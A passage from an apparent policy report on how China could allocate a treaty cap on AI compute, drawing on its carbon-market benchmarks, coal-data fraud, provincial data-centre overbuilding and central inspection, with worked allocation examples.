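correction = 1.015^(16 − 20F) when F is below 65 per cent, and 1 otherwise

Take an invented 600 MW coal unit that generates 2.5 million megawatt-hours, emits 2.05 million tonnes and supplies no heat. At an average load of 70 per cent, it gets no correction:

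2,500,000 × 0.7910 = 1,977,500 allowances

1,977,500 − 2,050,000 = −72,500

The owner has to buy 72,500 allowances, which would have cost about 4.5 million yuan at the average price for 2025. If the unit had produced the same electricity and emissions at 60 per cent load, the correction would have been 1.061. The owner would have received about 2,098,800 allowances and had 48,800 to sell.

The correction starts abruptly at 65 per cent. A unit just below that line gets 4.6 per cent more allowances than one just above it, a difference of about 90,000 allowances for the plant in the example. In July 2026 the ministry proposed lowering the line to 50 per cent, according to Sxcoal's *China tightens carbon market rules, cuts free quotas for power sector* (2026). If the formula stays the same, the jump there would be 9 per cent.

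Two further provisions limit shortages. A gas unit with too few allowances receives enough extra to cover its emissions, and no company's shortage can exceed 20 per cent of what it emitted. If a company emits 10 million tonnes and the formula yields only 7 million allowances, the province raises its allocation to 8 million.

### Why the formula did not fix total emissions

A large coal unit that emits 0.77 tonnes per megawatt-hour receives 0.791 allowances per megawatt-hour. If it generates more, both its emissions and its surplus of allowances grow. The national total is the sum of the allowances all firms receive under the formula, so if all power plants generated 10 per cent more, the total would rise by about 10 per cent.

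The formula still gives owners a reason to burn less coal per megawatt-hour, and the ministry can tighten it by lowering the benchmark. So far it has done this gently. For 2023, it worked out the benchmark at which allowances would have matched what companies owed, then set the actual benchmark 0.4 per cent lower for large coal units, 0.8 per cent lower for other coal units and 2 per cent higher for gas. For 2024, it lowered the benchmark by another 0.5 per cent.

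In the first compliance period, firms received more allowances than they needed. LSEG's *H1 2026 China ETS Supply, Demand & Price Update* (2026) estimates that the ministry issued 9.01 billion against 8.68 billion tonnes of emissions, a surplus of nearly 4 per cent.

The ministry can also issue the final rules after the year they cover. It issued its plan for power companies' 2025 allowances in September 2026, so plant managers had to decide how much coal to burn in 2025 without knowing the benchmark.

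### Absolute caps and paid allowances

In 2025 the central leadership announced that China's carbon market would have absolute caps by 2027 and combine free and paid allowances, as Eco-Business' *China’s carbon market set to introduce absolute emissions caps by 2027* reported. LSEG expects the caps to cover only some industries. The ministry is also preparing to add chemicals, petrochemicals, aviation and paper to the market, according to Xinhua's *China aims to cover key industrial emitters in carbon market by 2027* (2025).

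The plan of September 2026 takes neither step. Allowances remain free and based on emissions per unit of output, though Xinhua described the plan as groundwork for paid allowances in later years. The method for steel, cement and aluminium is unchanged from 2025. For power companies, the July draft proposed cutting the benchmark by 0.35 per cent for 2025 and again for 2026. If the final values match the draft, coal plants could cancel out both cuts by generating only about 0.7 per cent more electricity.

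The ministry also intends to coordinate allowances with the rules on replacing old factories and controlling output. This coordination could limit steel emissions even without a carbon cap, if the output controls hold.

A modelling study covered in Carbon Pulse's *Gradual phase-in of ETS auctions offers best route* (2026) recommended phasing in auctions gradually and tightening caps, and warned that abrupt reform could destabilise prices and endanger the power supply.

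### Prices, trading and results

The average price of an allowance fell from 96 yuan in 2024 to 62 in 2025, according to LSEG, which attributes the fall to a limit on carrying old allowances into later years. A power company could keep 10,000 allowances plus 1.5 times its net sales during 2024 and 2025, and any others would become worthless. A company with 250,000 spare allowances therefore had to sell 96,000 to keep the remaining 154,000. The rule was meant to stop hoarding, and it did so by pushing many companies to sell at once. By 4 September 2026 the price was back at 93.66 yuan, or about $14, according to Sxcoal's *Weekly* (2026).

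Trading is thin for a market of this size. Firms traded 99.6 million allowances between January and early September 2026, equal to about 3 per cent of a year's emissions from the three new industries alone. Large negotiated deals made up 78 per cent of the volume in the first week of September. Trading depends heavily on the surrender deadline. Only 6.5 million allowances changed hands in the first quarter of 2025, just after a deadline had passed. Under a compute allowance, a start-up that needed to buy a few hundred H100e in a quiet month might find no seller.

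Formal compliance has been high. By the ministry's count, firms surrendered 99.5 per cent of the allowances they owed in the first period. This is weak evidence that they cut emissions, because most had received enough free allowances to comply without changing anything.

Jingbo Cui and colleagues estimated in a peer-reviewed 2021 paper that the earlier regional pilot markets had cut participating firms' emissions by 16.7 per cent. He et al. (2026), in *Carbon Markets in China*, conclude that the national market has not helped control either total emissions or emissions per unit of output. Their work is a set of conference slides that has not been peer reviewed, and its emissions chart ends in 2023, before the latest benchmark cuts. The two findings are compatible because, as He et al. describe them, the pilots had caps based on past emissions, whereas national allowances grow with output.

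### Faked coal tests

The market's best-known frauds involved coal samples. A power plant that did not test the carbon content of its coal had to use a deliberately high default value. A plant could therefore lower its reported emissions with a test report, without any change at the plant itself.

Around the time trading began in 2021, officials disclosed that a company in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, had altered its test reports. In March 2022 the ministry publicly named four consulting and testing firms, including some that the state relied on to catch false data. It accused one of altering reports and coaching clients to prepare false coal samples, and another of poor checks that led to false conclusions.

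Penalties were then too small to be much of a deterrent. A firm that lied about its emissions or failed to surrender enough allowances faced a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, although officials could also deduct the missing amount from its next allocation. The State Council's Interim Regulations on carbon trading raised the fines in May 2024. 生态环境部's *全国碳市场发展报告(2024)* (2024), the ministry's yearly report on the market, lists the regulations among the main recent advances. A firm that fails to surrender enough allowances now faces a fine of five to ten times the market value of the missing ones, or roughly 23 to 45 million yuan for the plant in the example. A firm that falsifies data can lose its illegal gains and pay a fine of five to ten times those gains. If it refuses to correct the data, officials can cut its next allocation by half or more.

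The ministry also made firms file key data every month, which leaves them less time to fabricate a year's records afterwards. In August 2026, it and two other agencies issued guidelines to improve measurement in steel and cement.

A compute limit based on yearly FLOP would create the same temptation as the coal default. If a data centre had no usage logs, officials would sensibly assume that its chips had run at their peak rate all year. An owner whose logs showed 40 per cent of peak would use up only 40 per cent as much of its allowance. This would encourage honest owners to keep good logs, but it would also give dishonest owners a reason to fake them. Officials would need their own access to the chips or the meters, because an auditor paid by the owner has a reason to accept the owner's logs.

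### Data centres in local carbon markets

The national market covers only direct emissions, so a data centre that buys its electricity from the grid is outside it. Some local carbon markets do include data centres. Shanghai's environment bureau proposes to cover those that emit at least 10,000 tonnes a year in 2026 and to calculate their basic allowance as:

allowance = electricity used by the computing equipment × benchmark

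Shanghai used the same formula in 2025. Beijing also multiplies a data centre's activity by a benchmark, and Guangdong has put data centres on its list of covered industries.

Shanghai counts the electricity that reaches the servers as a data center's output and bases the allowance on it. Emissions also depend on cooling, so an owner gains from cooling the building more efficiently, but gains nothing comparable from installing more efficient chips. Huawei's 910Cs need nearly a third more power than H100s of the same total rated performance, so their owner would receive nearly a third more allowances.

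Shanghai also sets a total for its whole market, 80 million tonnes for 2026, which includes a reserve. The reserve presumably helps the bureau stay within the total if the formula yields more allowances than expected. Combining a formula with a fixed total is closer to what a treaty would require than anything in the national market.

### What would count as output

A benchmark for compute would work the same way as one for power plants:

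allowance = output × standard amount of compute per unit of output

A megawatt-hour from one plant is as useful as a megawatt-hour from another. AI companies produce nothing so uniform.

Tokens are the closest candidate, since the telecom operators already sell AI output by the token. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, needs about 98 billion FLOP per token, while Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1-Pro, with 22 billion, needs 44 billion. Under a single benchmark, DeepSeek would get the same allowance per token as the laboratory, although each of its tokens takes more than twice as much computation. It could make up for this by moving its customers to a smaller model or letting its models write longer answers. It would get no allowance for training, which produces no tokens for customers.

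Officials could count training runs instead, but one run may take a thousand times as much computing as another. With an equal allowance per run, companies would split their work into many small runs. If officials weighted each run by its FLOP, allowances would depend on the amount of compute used, and a company that found a way to train an equally good model with half the calculations would lose half its allowance.

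Revenue is easier to audit and covers every kind of work. But DeepSeek gives away the parameters of its models, and a public laboratory may sell almost nothing. ByteDance could raise its revenue on paper by having one subsidiary bill another for AI services.

Officials could set separate benchmarks for chatbots, video generation and research, as the environment ministry has four for power units. This would make comparisons fairer, but it would also protect inefficient users. A unit burning coal waste gets a 4 per cent larger allowance per megawatt-hour than a large conventional one, so its owner has less reason to replace it. A separate benchmark for Huawei chips would compensate centres that had followed orders to buy them, but it would also weaken their incentive to improve their software. Companies would also have a reason to classify their work under the most generous benchmark.

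### Three firms under one cap

Suppose a treaty limits a country to 100,000 H100e and officials decide to measure output in tokens. The benchmark is 10 H100e for every billion tokens served per day. Three hypothetical firms, A, B and C, start with exactly the computing power they need.

In the first year, A doubles its output by improving its software, B raises its output by a third and C stays the same. None of them has added a chip. The formula now gives them 160,000 H100e in total, which would breach the treaty by 60 per cent. To stay within the cap, officials have to multiply every allowance by the same factor:

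scaling factor = cap ÷ sum of formula allowances = 100,000 ÷ 160,000 = 0.625

| Firm | Starting allowance, H100e | Tokens per day after one year, billions | Formula allowance, H100e | Scaled allowance, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 62,500 |
| B | 30,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 16,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 |

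B has become a third more productive but still loses a sixth of its allowance, because A improved faster. In the national carbon market, A's growth would not have reduced B's allowance. Under a fixed cap, every firm has a direct interest in challenging its competitors' figures, which might help auditors.

The transfer does raise total output. If each firm keeps its new efficiency, the three will serve about 17,080 billion tokens a day in the second year, 7 per cent more than before, with the same number of H100e. This gain is the main argument for a benchmark over grandfathering, which would leave A with 50,000 H100e however well it used them.

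A's share keeps growing even if no firm improves further, because A now has more chips and so produces more. In the next round A gets about 73,200 H100e, while B falls to 19,500 and C to 7,300. After a few more rounds A would have nearly everything. Beijing might accept this among chatbot companies, but it would be unlikely to if C were a university or the only firm working on medical models.

Reallocation would be slower if no firm could lose more than a fifth of its allowance in a year. C would then keep 16,000 H100e in the first reallocation. A and B would divide the other 84,000 in proportion to their output, getting 60,000 and 24,000. The carbon market has a similar limit on shortages, but there the province covers the difference with new allowances. Under a cap, C's extra 3,500 H100e have to come from A and B.

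Officials would also have to finish the calculation before the year began. Power companies had until the end of 2025 to surrender allowances for 2024, and a company that had emitted too much could buy the allowances it lacked. A cap on chips held would not allow that delay. Under a cap on yearly FLOP, a firm could buy another firm's unused allowances only if any were left, and no later purchase could undo a training run that had taken the country over its total.

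## Provincial governments as intermediate allocators

Provincial governments already divide energy targets among cities and calculate carbon allowances for firms, so Beijing would probably need them to help divide a compute allowance too. But they would have a stake in the outcome, since some have spent years attracting data centres, often without enough customers, and would want to keep the chips running.

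### What a province controls

Shanghai has many of China's AI companies but little room for data centers. Inner Mongolia, which has nearly as many people (about 24 million to Shanghai's 25 million), has the data centers but few AI companies.

| Lever | Inner Mongolia | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Large plots in development zones | Scarce; city guidelines cover the choice of site |
| Project approval | Steers large sites towards its clusters | Feasibility study, energy quota and later inspections |
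| Power connection | The region's own grid company in the west | State Grid, a centrally owned company |
| Money | In Hohhot, a 3-billion-yuan industry fund and 128 million yuan a year in support | Mainly vouchers for compute, models and data |
| Computing platform | Regional platform for monitoring and scheduling | City platform, plus one run by a city-owned company |

Land is cheap in Inner Mongolia. VNET, a data-centre company, has planned a cluster on 73 hectares in the city of Ulanqab, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*. *Trung Quốc biến thủ phủ khoai tây thành trung tâm AI*, from the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, reported that a potato farmer there received just over 200,000 yuan for 0.7 hectares. At that rate, compensation for VNET's whole site would be about 21 million yuan, roughly the price of 90 Nvidia H200s.

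Electricity gives the region more control. State Grid connects data centres in most of China, but in western Inner Mongolia, which includes Ulanqab and Hohhot, the regional government owns the grid company. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 490 megawatts. By mid-2026 the city's existing and planned data centres totalled 12.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Xinmin Weekly, more than ten times what was running a year earlier. The grid company can't connect all of that at once, so which sites it connects first partly determines which companies can expand.

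Officials can use funding to influence a centre both before and after it opens. Lian (2026) reports that the industry fund invests in computing, AI and data businesses, and that Hohhot's yearly support includes 50 million yuan of compute vouchers and 20 million yuan for using AI models. This support helps to find customers for the centres that the fund helps to build.

Shanghai offers builders less and sets more conditions. The city's 2025 guidelines for AI computing centres require applicants to conduct a feasibility study, justify the project's size, purpose and intended users, and accept supervision for as long as the centre operates. Shanghai can also act through companies it owns. One of them, the technology group INESA, runs a scheduling platform that had 15 suppliers and offered more than 18,000 PFLOPS in mid-2025, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent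 Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025).

Provinces also help choose who runs the regional nodes of MIIT's computing network. Under MIIT's February 2026 notice, a province's industry department and the local telecoms regulator jointly apply for a node and name the companies that will build and operate it. The builder needs at least 50 million yuan of registered capital, which a provincial state company can easily raise.

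### Why they build too much

Construction counts towards a province's growth as soon as it starts, long before anyone knows whether the finished project will attract customers. Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* reports that Ulanqab has signed 109 computing projects worth more than 700 billion yuan. In one development zone, 22 of them were under construction in 2026 and employed nearly 30,000 workers.

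The income is much smaller so far. CGTN's *From 'potato capital' to 'token city'* (2026) puts the revenue of Ulanqab's computing industry at 5.68 billion yuan for January to August 2026. At that pace, a full year would bring in about 8.5 billion yuan, or 1.2 per cent of the signed investment. Many of the projects are unfinished, so the ratio should improve. But a company that runs its own models in Ulanqab may record the revenue in Beijing or Shenzhen, so Ulanqab may get less tax than it hoped for. Inner Mongolian officials say they don't want the region to remain a mere "landlord of data centers".

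Prestige also motivates local governments. Ulanqab, which used to call itself China's potato capital, has a three-year plan to become its "token capital" and has streets named after Alibaba, Huawei and Apple. In March 2026 Hohhot's mayor, He Haidong, used his seat in the national legislature to ask for more computing investment in central and western cities with plentiful resources, according to China Daily's *Hohhot's mayor sketches vision for future of computing power industry* (2026).

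Cities outside the eight hubs often try to make up for their weaker position with subsidies. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi, has set up a 2-billion-yuan fund and had invested 1.085 billion by June 2026, mainly in power and computing infrastructure (Zhang and Xu, 2026). The city also subsidises computing and electricity. Officials can spend such a fund only by building or investing, whether or not local companies need more chips.

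An official who approves a bad project has often moved to another post by the time it fails. At a Party meeting in July 2025, Xi Jinping complained about officials who make reckless decisions, assure everyone that all is well and then slip away, according to Saxena, in *China’s Xi Issues Rare Warning on Over-Investment in EVs, AI*. Local governments are left with the debts. Their hidden debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion at the end of 2025, according to official figures, but much of the fall came from Beijing replacing hidden debt with official bonds.

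### Full racks and idle chips

At the end of June 2026, 71.4 per cent of China's data-centre racks were occupied, well above the NDRC's goal of 60 per cent for the end of 2025. This is the latest national figure, and it comes from Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School, as cited in *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026), a South China Morning Post story carried by The Korea Times. In Ulanqab, 460,000 of 720,000 racks, or 64 per cent, were in operation in autumn 2026. Some of the others may have been too new to have tenants.

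Rack occupancy says little about how heavily anyone uses AI chips. Suppose a centre has 1,000 racks and has installed eight accelerators in each of 714 of them. Customers have leased 80 per cent of the chips, which run jobs half the time, at 40 per cent of their peak rate. The centre's managers could truthfully give any of these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Racks occupied | 71.4% |
| Chips leased | 80% |
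| Chips running a job at a given moment | 40% |
| Calculations done, as a share of the installed chips' peak | 16% |

Nobody seems to publish a national figure for any of the last three, so the evidence on idle chips is mostly anecdotal. Study Times wrote that computing centres built by some local-government-backed companies had bought low-end and mid-range chips that can't meet the demands of large models. United Daily News reported that a founder of a company that tunes AI software told the financial news agency Cailianshe that many servers with domestic chips run inefficiently. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his complaint fits what is known about Huawei's software.

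Large companies cannot get enough computing power. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that the company had always been short of it. Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3 per cent in 2025, less than planned, because the company couldn't buy enough chips.

Computing power can be scarce while capacity sits idle, because much of the idle capacity is unsuitable for AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the same Korea Times story, found that older data centres often cannot house AI servers and are expensive to convert. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts without the rest of the server, more than twice what a 2.5-kilowatt cabinet can supply.

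Under a cap on the stock of chips, China would lose least by giving up idle low-end chips. But this would hurt the cities that own them, because a centre that has to switch off its chips cannot repay its loans. A provincial government dividing its own allowance might therefore protect these centres and take compute from a private company that was using it well.

### Beijing's attempts at restraint

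Central officials have warned against duplicate projects for more than two years. In March 2024 Xi told provinces not to rush into new industries all at once. In July 2025 he named AI, computing power and electric vehicles and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" (Free Malaysia Today, *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke*, 2025). In August the NDRC promised to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI and to encourage provinces to build on their own strengths (Fortune, 2025).

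The 2026 measures mostly steer the building of infrastructure and improve its use. In May the NDRC and three other agencies issued the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026) to coordinate computing with power supply. The plan calls for facilities to cluster in an orderly way in areas rich in renewable energy, according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026). In June an NDRC spokeswoman, Li Chao, promised closer matching of supply and demand but said that market forces would play the decisive role, Science and Technology Daily reported. In July the State Council heard the results of a central inspection of the "six networks" and asked for a better balance between building infrastructure and using it, according to People's Daily (2026).

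None of these measures bans computing centres outside the hubs, and building there continues. Karamay, an oil city in Xinjiang, had 17,000 PFLOPS of computing power at the end of 2024 and aims for more than 100,000, according to a People's Daily report carried by AFPBB News.

Accounts of Xi's visit to Ulanqab on 16 October differ in emphasis. The Korea Times, like Ginger River Review, stresses his warning against disorderly expansion. Xinhua's account, as relayed by Lianhe Zaobao, says he asked officials to run finished centres efficiently and complete the others on schedule. He also told regions to follow local conditions and hold a "correct view" of political achievement, which usually means not chasing impressive projects. Ulanqab suits such centres because it is windy, cold and close to Beijing, so the warning was probably aimed more at places that might copy it.

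Study Times quoted his remarks on 25 November in its commentary on idle centres. But local officials also hear a different message from Beijing, and a governor who wants to build can easily find official support. At a briefing in July, the NDRC cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan of new investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030. That averages 800 billion yuan a year, nearly three times the total capital spending of the three state telecom operators in 2025.

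### Local protection and central inspectors

A treaty would give local officials another reason to protect their computing centres. This would be a problem for proposals such as *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, which calls for a 20-year halt to the most powerful AI, enforced by independent national regulators. In China, central ministries could appoint capable regulators, but much of the daily enforcement would fall to local governments, whose leaders advance their careers through growth, investment and prestige. Officials in a city with a famous AI laboratory might therefore tone down its safety assessments, filter the information that reaches regulators or delay inspections until the laboratory was ready.

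During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. Their behaviour changed when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. Central inspection can therefore override local protection, at least when the leadership cares enough about the result.

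A computing case from Jiangxi supports both the objection and the reply. Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou, gave a cryptocurrency-mining company money and help with its electricity supply between 2017 and 2021, and had officials falsify statistics to hide it. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Beijing punished him severely, but he had protected the company for about four years, long enough for a developer to finish many forbidden training runs.

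Inspectors would also need records that the province did not control. In Shanghai they could compare a data centre's report with State Grid's electricity figures, but in Ulanqab those figures would come from a company owned by the regional government. Remote monitoring on the chips, or foreign inspectors at the largest sites, would make it harder for local officials to shield data centres. Small clusters owned by city companies would be the hardest to police, because there are many of them and their owners often work closely with the officials who would inspect them.

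Central inspectors are no help if the central government wants to protect a company. It can overrule a mayor, and it could use the same authority to order him to keep foreign inspectors away.

### Location, users or population

If Beijing divided the national allowance among provinces, each province's amount would be:

provincial allowance = national allowance × province's amount of the chosen basis ÷ national amount

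Suppose the national allowance were 1 million H100e. In mid-2026 Inner Mongolia had 13.6 per cent of China's reported AI compute and Shanghai had about 5.5 per cent. If the allowance were divided in proportion to reported compute, Inner Mongolia would receive 136,000 H100e and Shanghai about 55,000. If it were divided by population, each would receive fewer than 20,000, and provinces with many people and comparatively few chips, such as Henan, would gain most.

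Dividing the allowance by where users are located would favour the east, but it is uncertain by how much because no official series shows where customers are. As a rough indication, about 80 per cent of Karamay's capacity served companies in eastern China or abroad, so counting only local users would reduce its 17,000 PFLOPS to about 3,400.

An invented country with two provinces shows how much the choice matters. West has 40 million people and 70,000 H100e of chips, of which 56,000 serve customers in East. East has 60 million people and 30,000 H100e, all serving its own users. A treaty then limits the country to 80,000 H100e.

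| Basis | West's allowance | East's allowance | Chips that can run if provinces can't use their allowances elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | 56,000 | 24,000 | 80,000 |
| Location of users | 11,200 | 68,800 | 41,200 |
| Population | 32,000 | 48,000 | 62,000 |

If allowances are divided by where users are, East receives enough for 68,800 H100e but has only 30,000. West has to switch off most of its machines, many of which were serving users in East. The country then uses barely half of what the treaty permits. East could avoid this by assigning its spare 38,800 H100e of allowance to chips in West, so a user-based division would need a way to transfer allowances between provinces.

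Dividing by location wastes nothing, but it gives West's officials control over East's computing. They have to switch off 14,000 H100e, and if they protect every local customer, the whole cut falls on East's companies. East also has to switch off 6,000 H100e at home, so its users would lose 23 per cent of their compute in total, while West's users would lose nothing. East would want a rule that cuts apply equally to local and outside customers.

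Officials would also have to decide which province each user counts toward. If they went by company headquarters, Beijing would get the allowance for ByteDance's chips in Inner Mongolia, even when a factory in Guangdong was renting them. If they went by the final customer's location, some customers would open small offices in whichever province had allowance to spare.

Dividing the allowance by location would also reward the overbuilding that Beijing is trying to stop. Ulanqab's 260,000 empty racks would become valuable as soon as officials set a date for counting chips, and the city could fill them with cheap accelerators that nobody needed. Beijing could reduce this temptation by basing shares on an average of several past years, but that would penalise the places that have grown fastest. Computing electricity use in the Inner Mongolia hub grew by an average of 66.5 per cent a year over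 three years, compared with 33.3 per cent in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub, according to a People's Daily report republished by Huanqiu. At those rates, a three-year average would credit Inner Mongolia with 65 per cent of its latest use and Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei with 77 per cent.

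## Four ways China could divide a treaty allowance

No treaty allowance exists yet, so this section is analysis. Beijing could give each province a quota, give shares directly to firms, put chips into a central pool run by the state telecom operators, or leave existing chips alone and decide case by case who may install new ones.

| Route | Who decides | Basis | Enforcement | Likely winners | Main failure |
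|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial quotas | NDRC, then provincial governments | Chips located in the province, plus bargaining | Assessment of provincial leaders; central inspectors | Inner Mongolia and other hosts; city-owned centres | Provinces protect idle local centres |
| Shares for firms | NDRC or MIIT | Past holdings or past use | Chip register, usage logs, fines | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | Firms hoard chips or inflate their use; renters get nothing |
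| Central pool | NDA or science ministry, with operators running the chips | Officials' ranking of users and projects | Operators refuse jobs beyond a user's share | Telecom operators, laboratories, universities | Operators favour their own business |
| Approval of new chips | NDRC, MIIT and the commerce ministry | The number and purpose that each applicant states | Customs and chipmakers' sales records | Firms with good access to officials; Huawei | Existing chips stay where they are |

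Provincial quotas would be the most familiar method, since provinces have bargained over energy targets for 20 years. They would bargain hard over compute too. Hohhot, which had more than 125,000 PFLOPS in June 2026, plans to expand. Lian reports that the city wants to go from "China's cloud valley" to a "world computing valley". A 20 per cent cut would instead take away more than 25,000 PFLOPS. Inner Mongolia's leaders could avoid this cut only by getting a larger quota from Beijing or by cutting other cities, such as Ulanqab. ByteDance has data centres in several provinces and would have to negotiate with each province.

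Giving shares directly to firms would avoid that layer. Beijing has already done this on a small scale, when it allotted H200s to ByteDance and Tencent by name. Shares based on past holdings would be simpler than shares based on past use, because officials would only have to count chips, while measuring use requires logs they can trust. Either basis could hurt start-ups that rent chips. If Alibaba received the quota for chips that a start-up uses, it could end the lease and train its own models on them. Officials could prevent this by crediting past use to the start-up, but the start-up would then hold a quota without any chips.

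Some Chinese-language proposals on scarce compute, including MIIT's action plan for connecting public capacity, resemble a central pool. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology would assign the training of large foundation models to clusters of 10,000 high-end cards, and smaller models and inference to centres with hundreds of PFLOPS. Fang Lei, who chairs the computing company DataCanvas, wants to charge customers for the calculations they use instead of the hours they rent. He told China Securities Journal that most customers other than foundation-model developers rarely use more than 20 per cent of a GPU's capacity on a single business task. These proposals aim to get more work out of existing chips, which is politically much easier than choosing which users should lose chips.

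A pool would also need several ministries to cooperate. Li Ziyan and Wang Peng (2026) find in *算电协同新变局①*, a study for the rating agency Dagong, that departments lack coordination and that the systems for scheduling computing and electricity are disconnected. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also complicate pooling, because it treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to perform workloads together, or if the links between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total. A university with eight H100s could stay outside the monitoring rules on its own, but would come under them if it joined the pool.

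Approving new chips would require the least new administration. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that chip factories report their output, specifications and sales to an international registry. Inspectors would compare those reports with factory logs, customs papers and buyers' records. Beijing could use the same data to see who was getting each new Huawei chip.

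China could auction the allowance instead of relying on officials' judgement to divide it. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that its developers call a recommendation, not a prediction, governments cap the production of compute and sell permits to the highest bidders, who may resell them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that such permits spread the revenue widely but leave the chips with a few owners. In China those owners would probably be rich platforms such as ByteDance. An auction would also depart further from Chinese practice than any of the other routes, since China still gives out allowances in its national carbon market for free.

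### One cap, several results

Suppose China holds 1.25 million H100e and a treaty allows it 1 million. Private platforms such as Alibaba hold 700,000, telecom operators 300,000, local computing centres 200,000 and state-backed laboratories 50,000. The use rate is the share of each group's capacity that does useful work over a year. All of these figures are invented, though the low rate for local centres fits the complaints about idle chips.

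An equal cut multiplies every holding by 0.8. A division by use works as follows:

allowance = cap × (chips held × use rate) ÷ total compute in use

Platforms use 700 × 0.8 = 560 thousand H100e, and all holders use 805 thousand. The platforms' allowance is therefore 1,000 × 560 ÷ 805, or about 696 thousand. The table also shows the allowances if Beijing first reserves 200 thousand for state priorities and divides the remaining 800 thousand by use.

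| Holder | Chips held | Use rate | Equal cut | Share by use | 200 reserved, rest by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private platforms | 700 | 80% | 560 | 696 | 557 |
| Telecom operators | 300 | 50% | 240 | 186 | 149 |
| Local centres | 200 | 30% | 160 | 75 | 60 |
| Laboratories | 50 | 70% | 40 | 43 | 35 |
| State reserve | – | – | – | – | 200 |

All quantities are in thousands of H100e, and the last column adds up to 1,001 because of rounding.

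An equal cut falls hardest on the holders that use their chips most. To do the same work as before, platforms would have to raise their use rate from 80 to 100 per cent, which is impossible in practice because chips break down and wait for data. Local centres would only have to go from 30 to 37.5 per cent. If China divided the allowance by use instead, platforms would keep nearly all their chips and local centres would lose more than 60 per cent of theirs. Each group would then need a use rate of about 80 per cent to do the same work as before. Platforms already reach that rate, but local centres may never reach it with their present hardware.

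With the reserve, platforms get almost the same amount as they would under an equal cut. Their final total depends on who receives the reserve of 200. If Beijing lends half of it to Alibaba and ByteDance for national projects, the platforms end up with 657, not far below their original holdings. If telecom operators run the whole reserve for universities and hospitals, they would be allowed to operate 349 but own only 300. The obvious source for the other 49 is the 140 that local centres would have to switch off.

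Under provincial quotas, provincial leaders could spare local centres completely and cut everyone else in proportion. Local centres would then keep 200 thousand H100e, while platforms would get 533 thousand, operators 229 thousand and laboratories 38 thousand. Compared with an equal cut, local centres would keep 40 thousand more H100e of poorly used chips, and platforms would get about 27 thousand less.

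China could not meet this cap immediately by limiting approvals of new chips. If a quarter of the original stock wears out each year, the total would take almost ten months to fall from 1,250 to 1,000, even if officials approved nothing during that time. By the end of the first year it would be down to 937.5, and officials could approve 62.5 of new chips. After that, they could approve about 312 a year to replace those that wear out. After four years, officials would have approved every chip in China, so this method would eventually give the state the most control, although it disturbs owners least at the start.

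### Moving from today's chips to quotas

If allowances depended on holdings, companies would buy more chips before the baseline date. Suppose the platforms in the example bought another 100 thousand H100e. The national stock would rise to 1,350 thousand, everyone's holdings would shrink by 26 per cent, and the platforms' allowance would rise from 560 thousand to 593 thousand. The other holders would lose the 33 thousand that the platforms gained. If all holders increased their stocks by the same proportion, they would spend a lot of money and end up with the same allowances as before. Beijing could prevent some of this buying by choosing a baseline date that had already passed, but it would need reliable records of holdings on that date.

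Governments would have a similar dispute over national allowances. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the United States would object if each country's cap on robots depended on how many it already had. A cap per person, however, would reduce China's lead. The positions would probably be reversed for compute, because the United States has far more chips.

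Dividing the allowance by use would tempt owners to run pointless jobs. If the local centres in the example raised their use rate from 30 to 80 per cent this way, their allowance would rise from 75,000 to 177,000 H100e, and the platforms' would fall from 696,000 to 619,000. The extra work would occupy the equivalent of 100,000 more H100s. At 700 watts each and Inner Mongolian prices, the electricity would cost about 200 million yuan a year, or 2,000 yuan for each H100e of allowance gained. Renting out one H100 for a year at 10 yuan an hour would bring in more than 40 times that 2,000 yuan.

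Treaty inspectors would have no reason to stop companies from running pointless jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier reruns some of the recorded jobs in a data centre that both governments trust, then checks that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A pointless job would pass this test because the chips did run it. Chinese officials would need evidence that somebody wanted the result, such as payment from an unrelated customer. They could get that evidence for rented chips, but there is no such payment when a company like ByteDance trains its own models.

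If an owner loses the quota for a chip by scrapping it, the owner will keep the chip plugged in long after it has stopped being useful. Steelmakers had the same reason to keep old furnaces, whose capacity they could swap for new. Scher and colleagues would count broken and retired chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not free up any allowance by putting chips in storage. If a cap on holdings included that rule, China would have to destroy or export 250,000 H100e in the example. That many new H100s would have cost nearly $8 billion at 2025 prices. Beijing could encourage scrapping by letting owners keep the quota for a year or two after a chip is destroyed.

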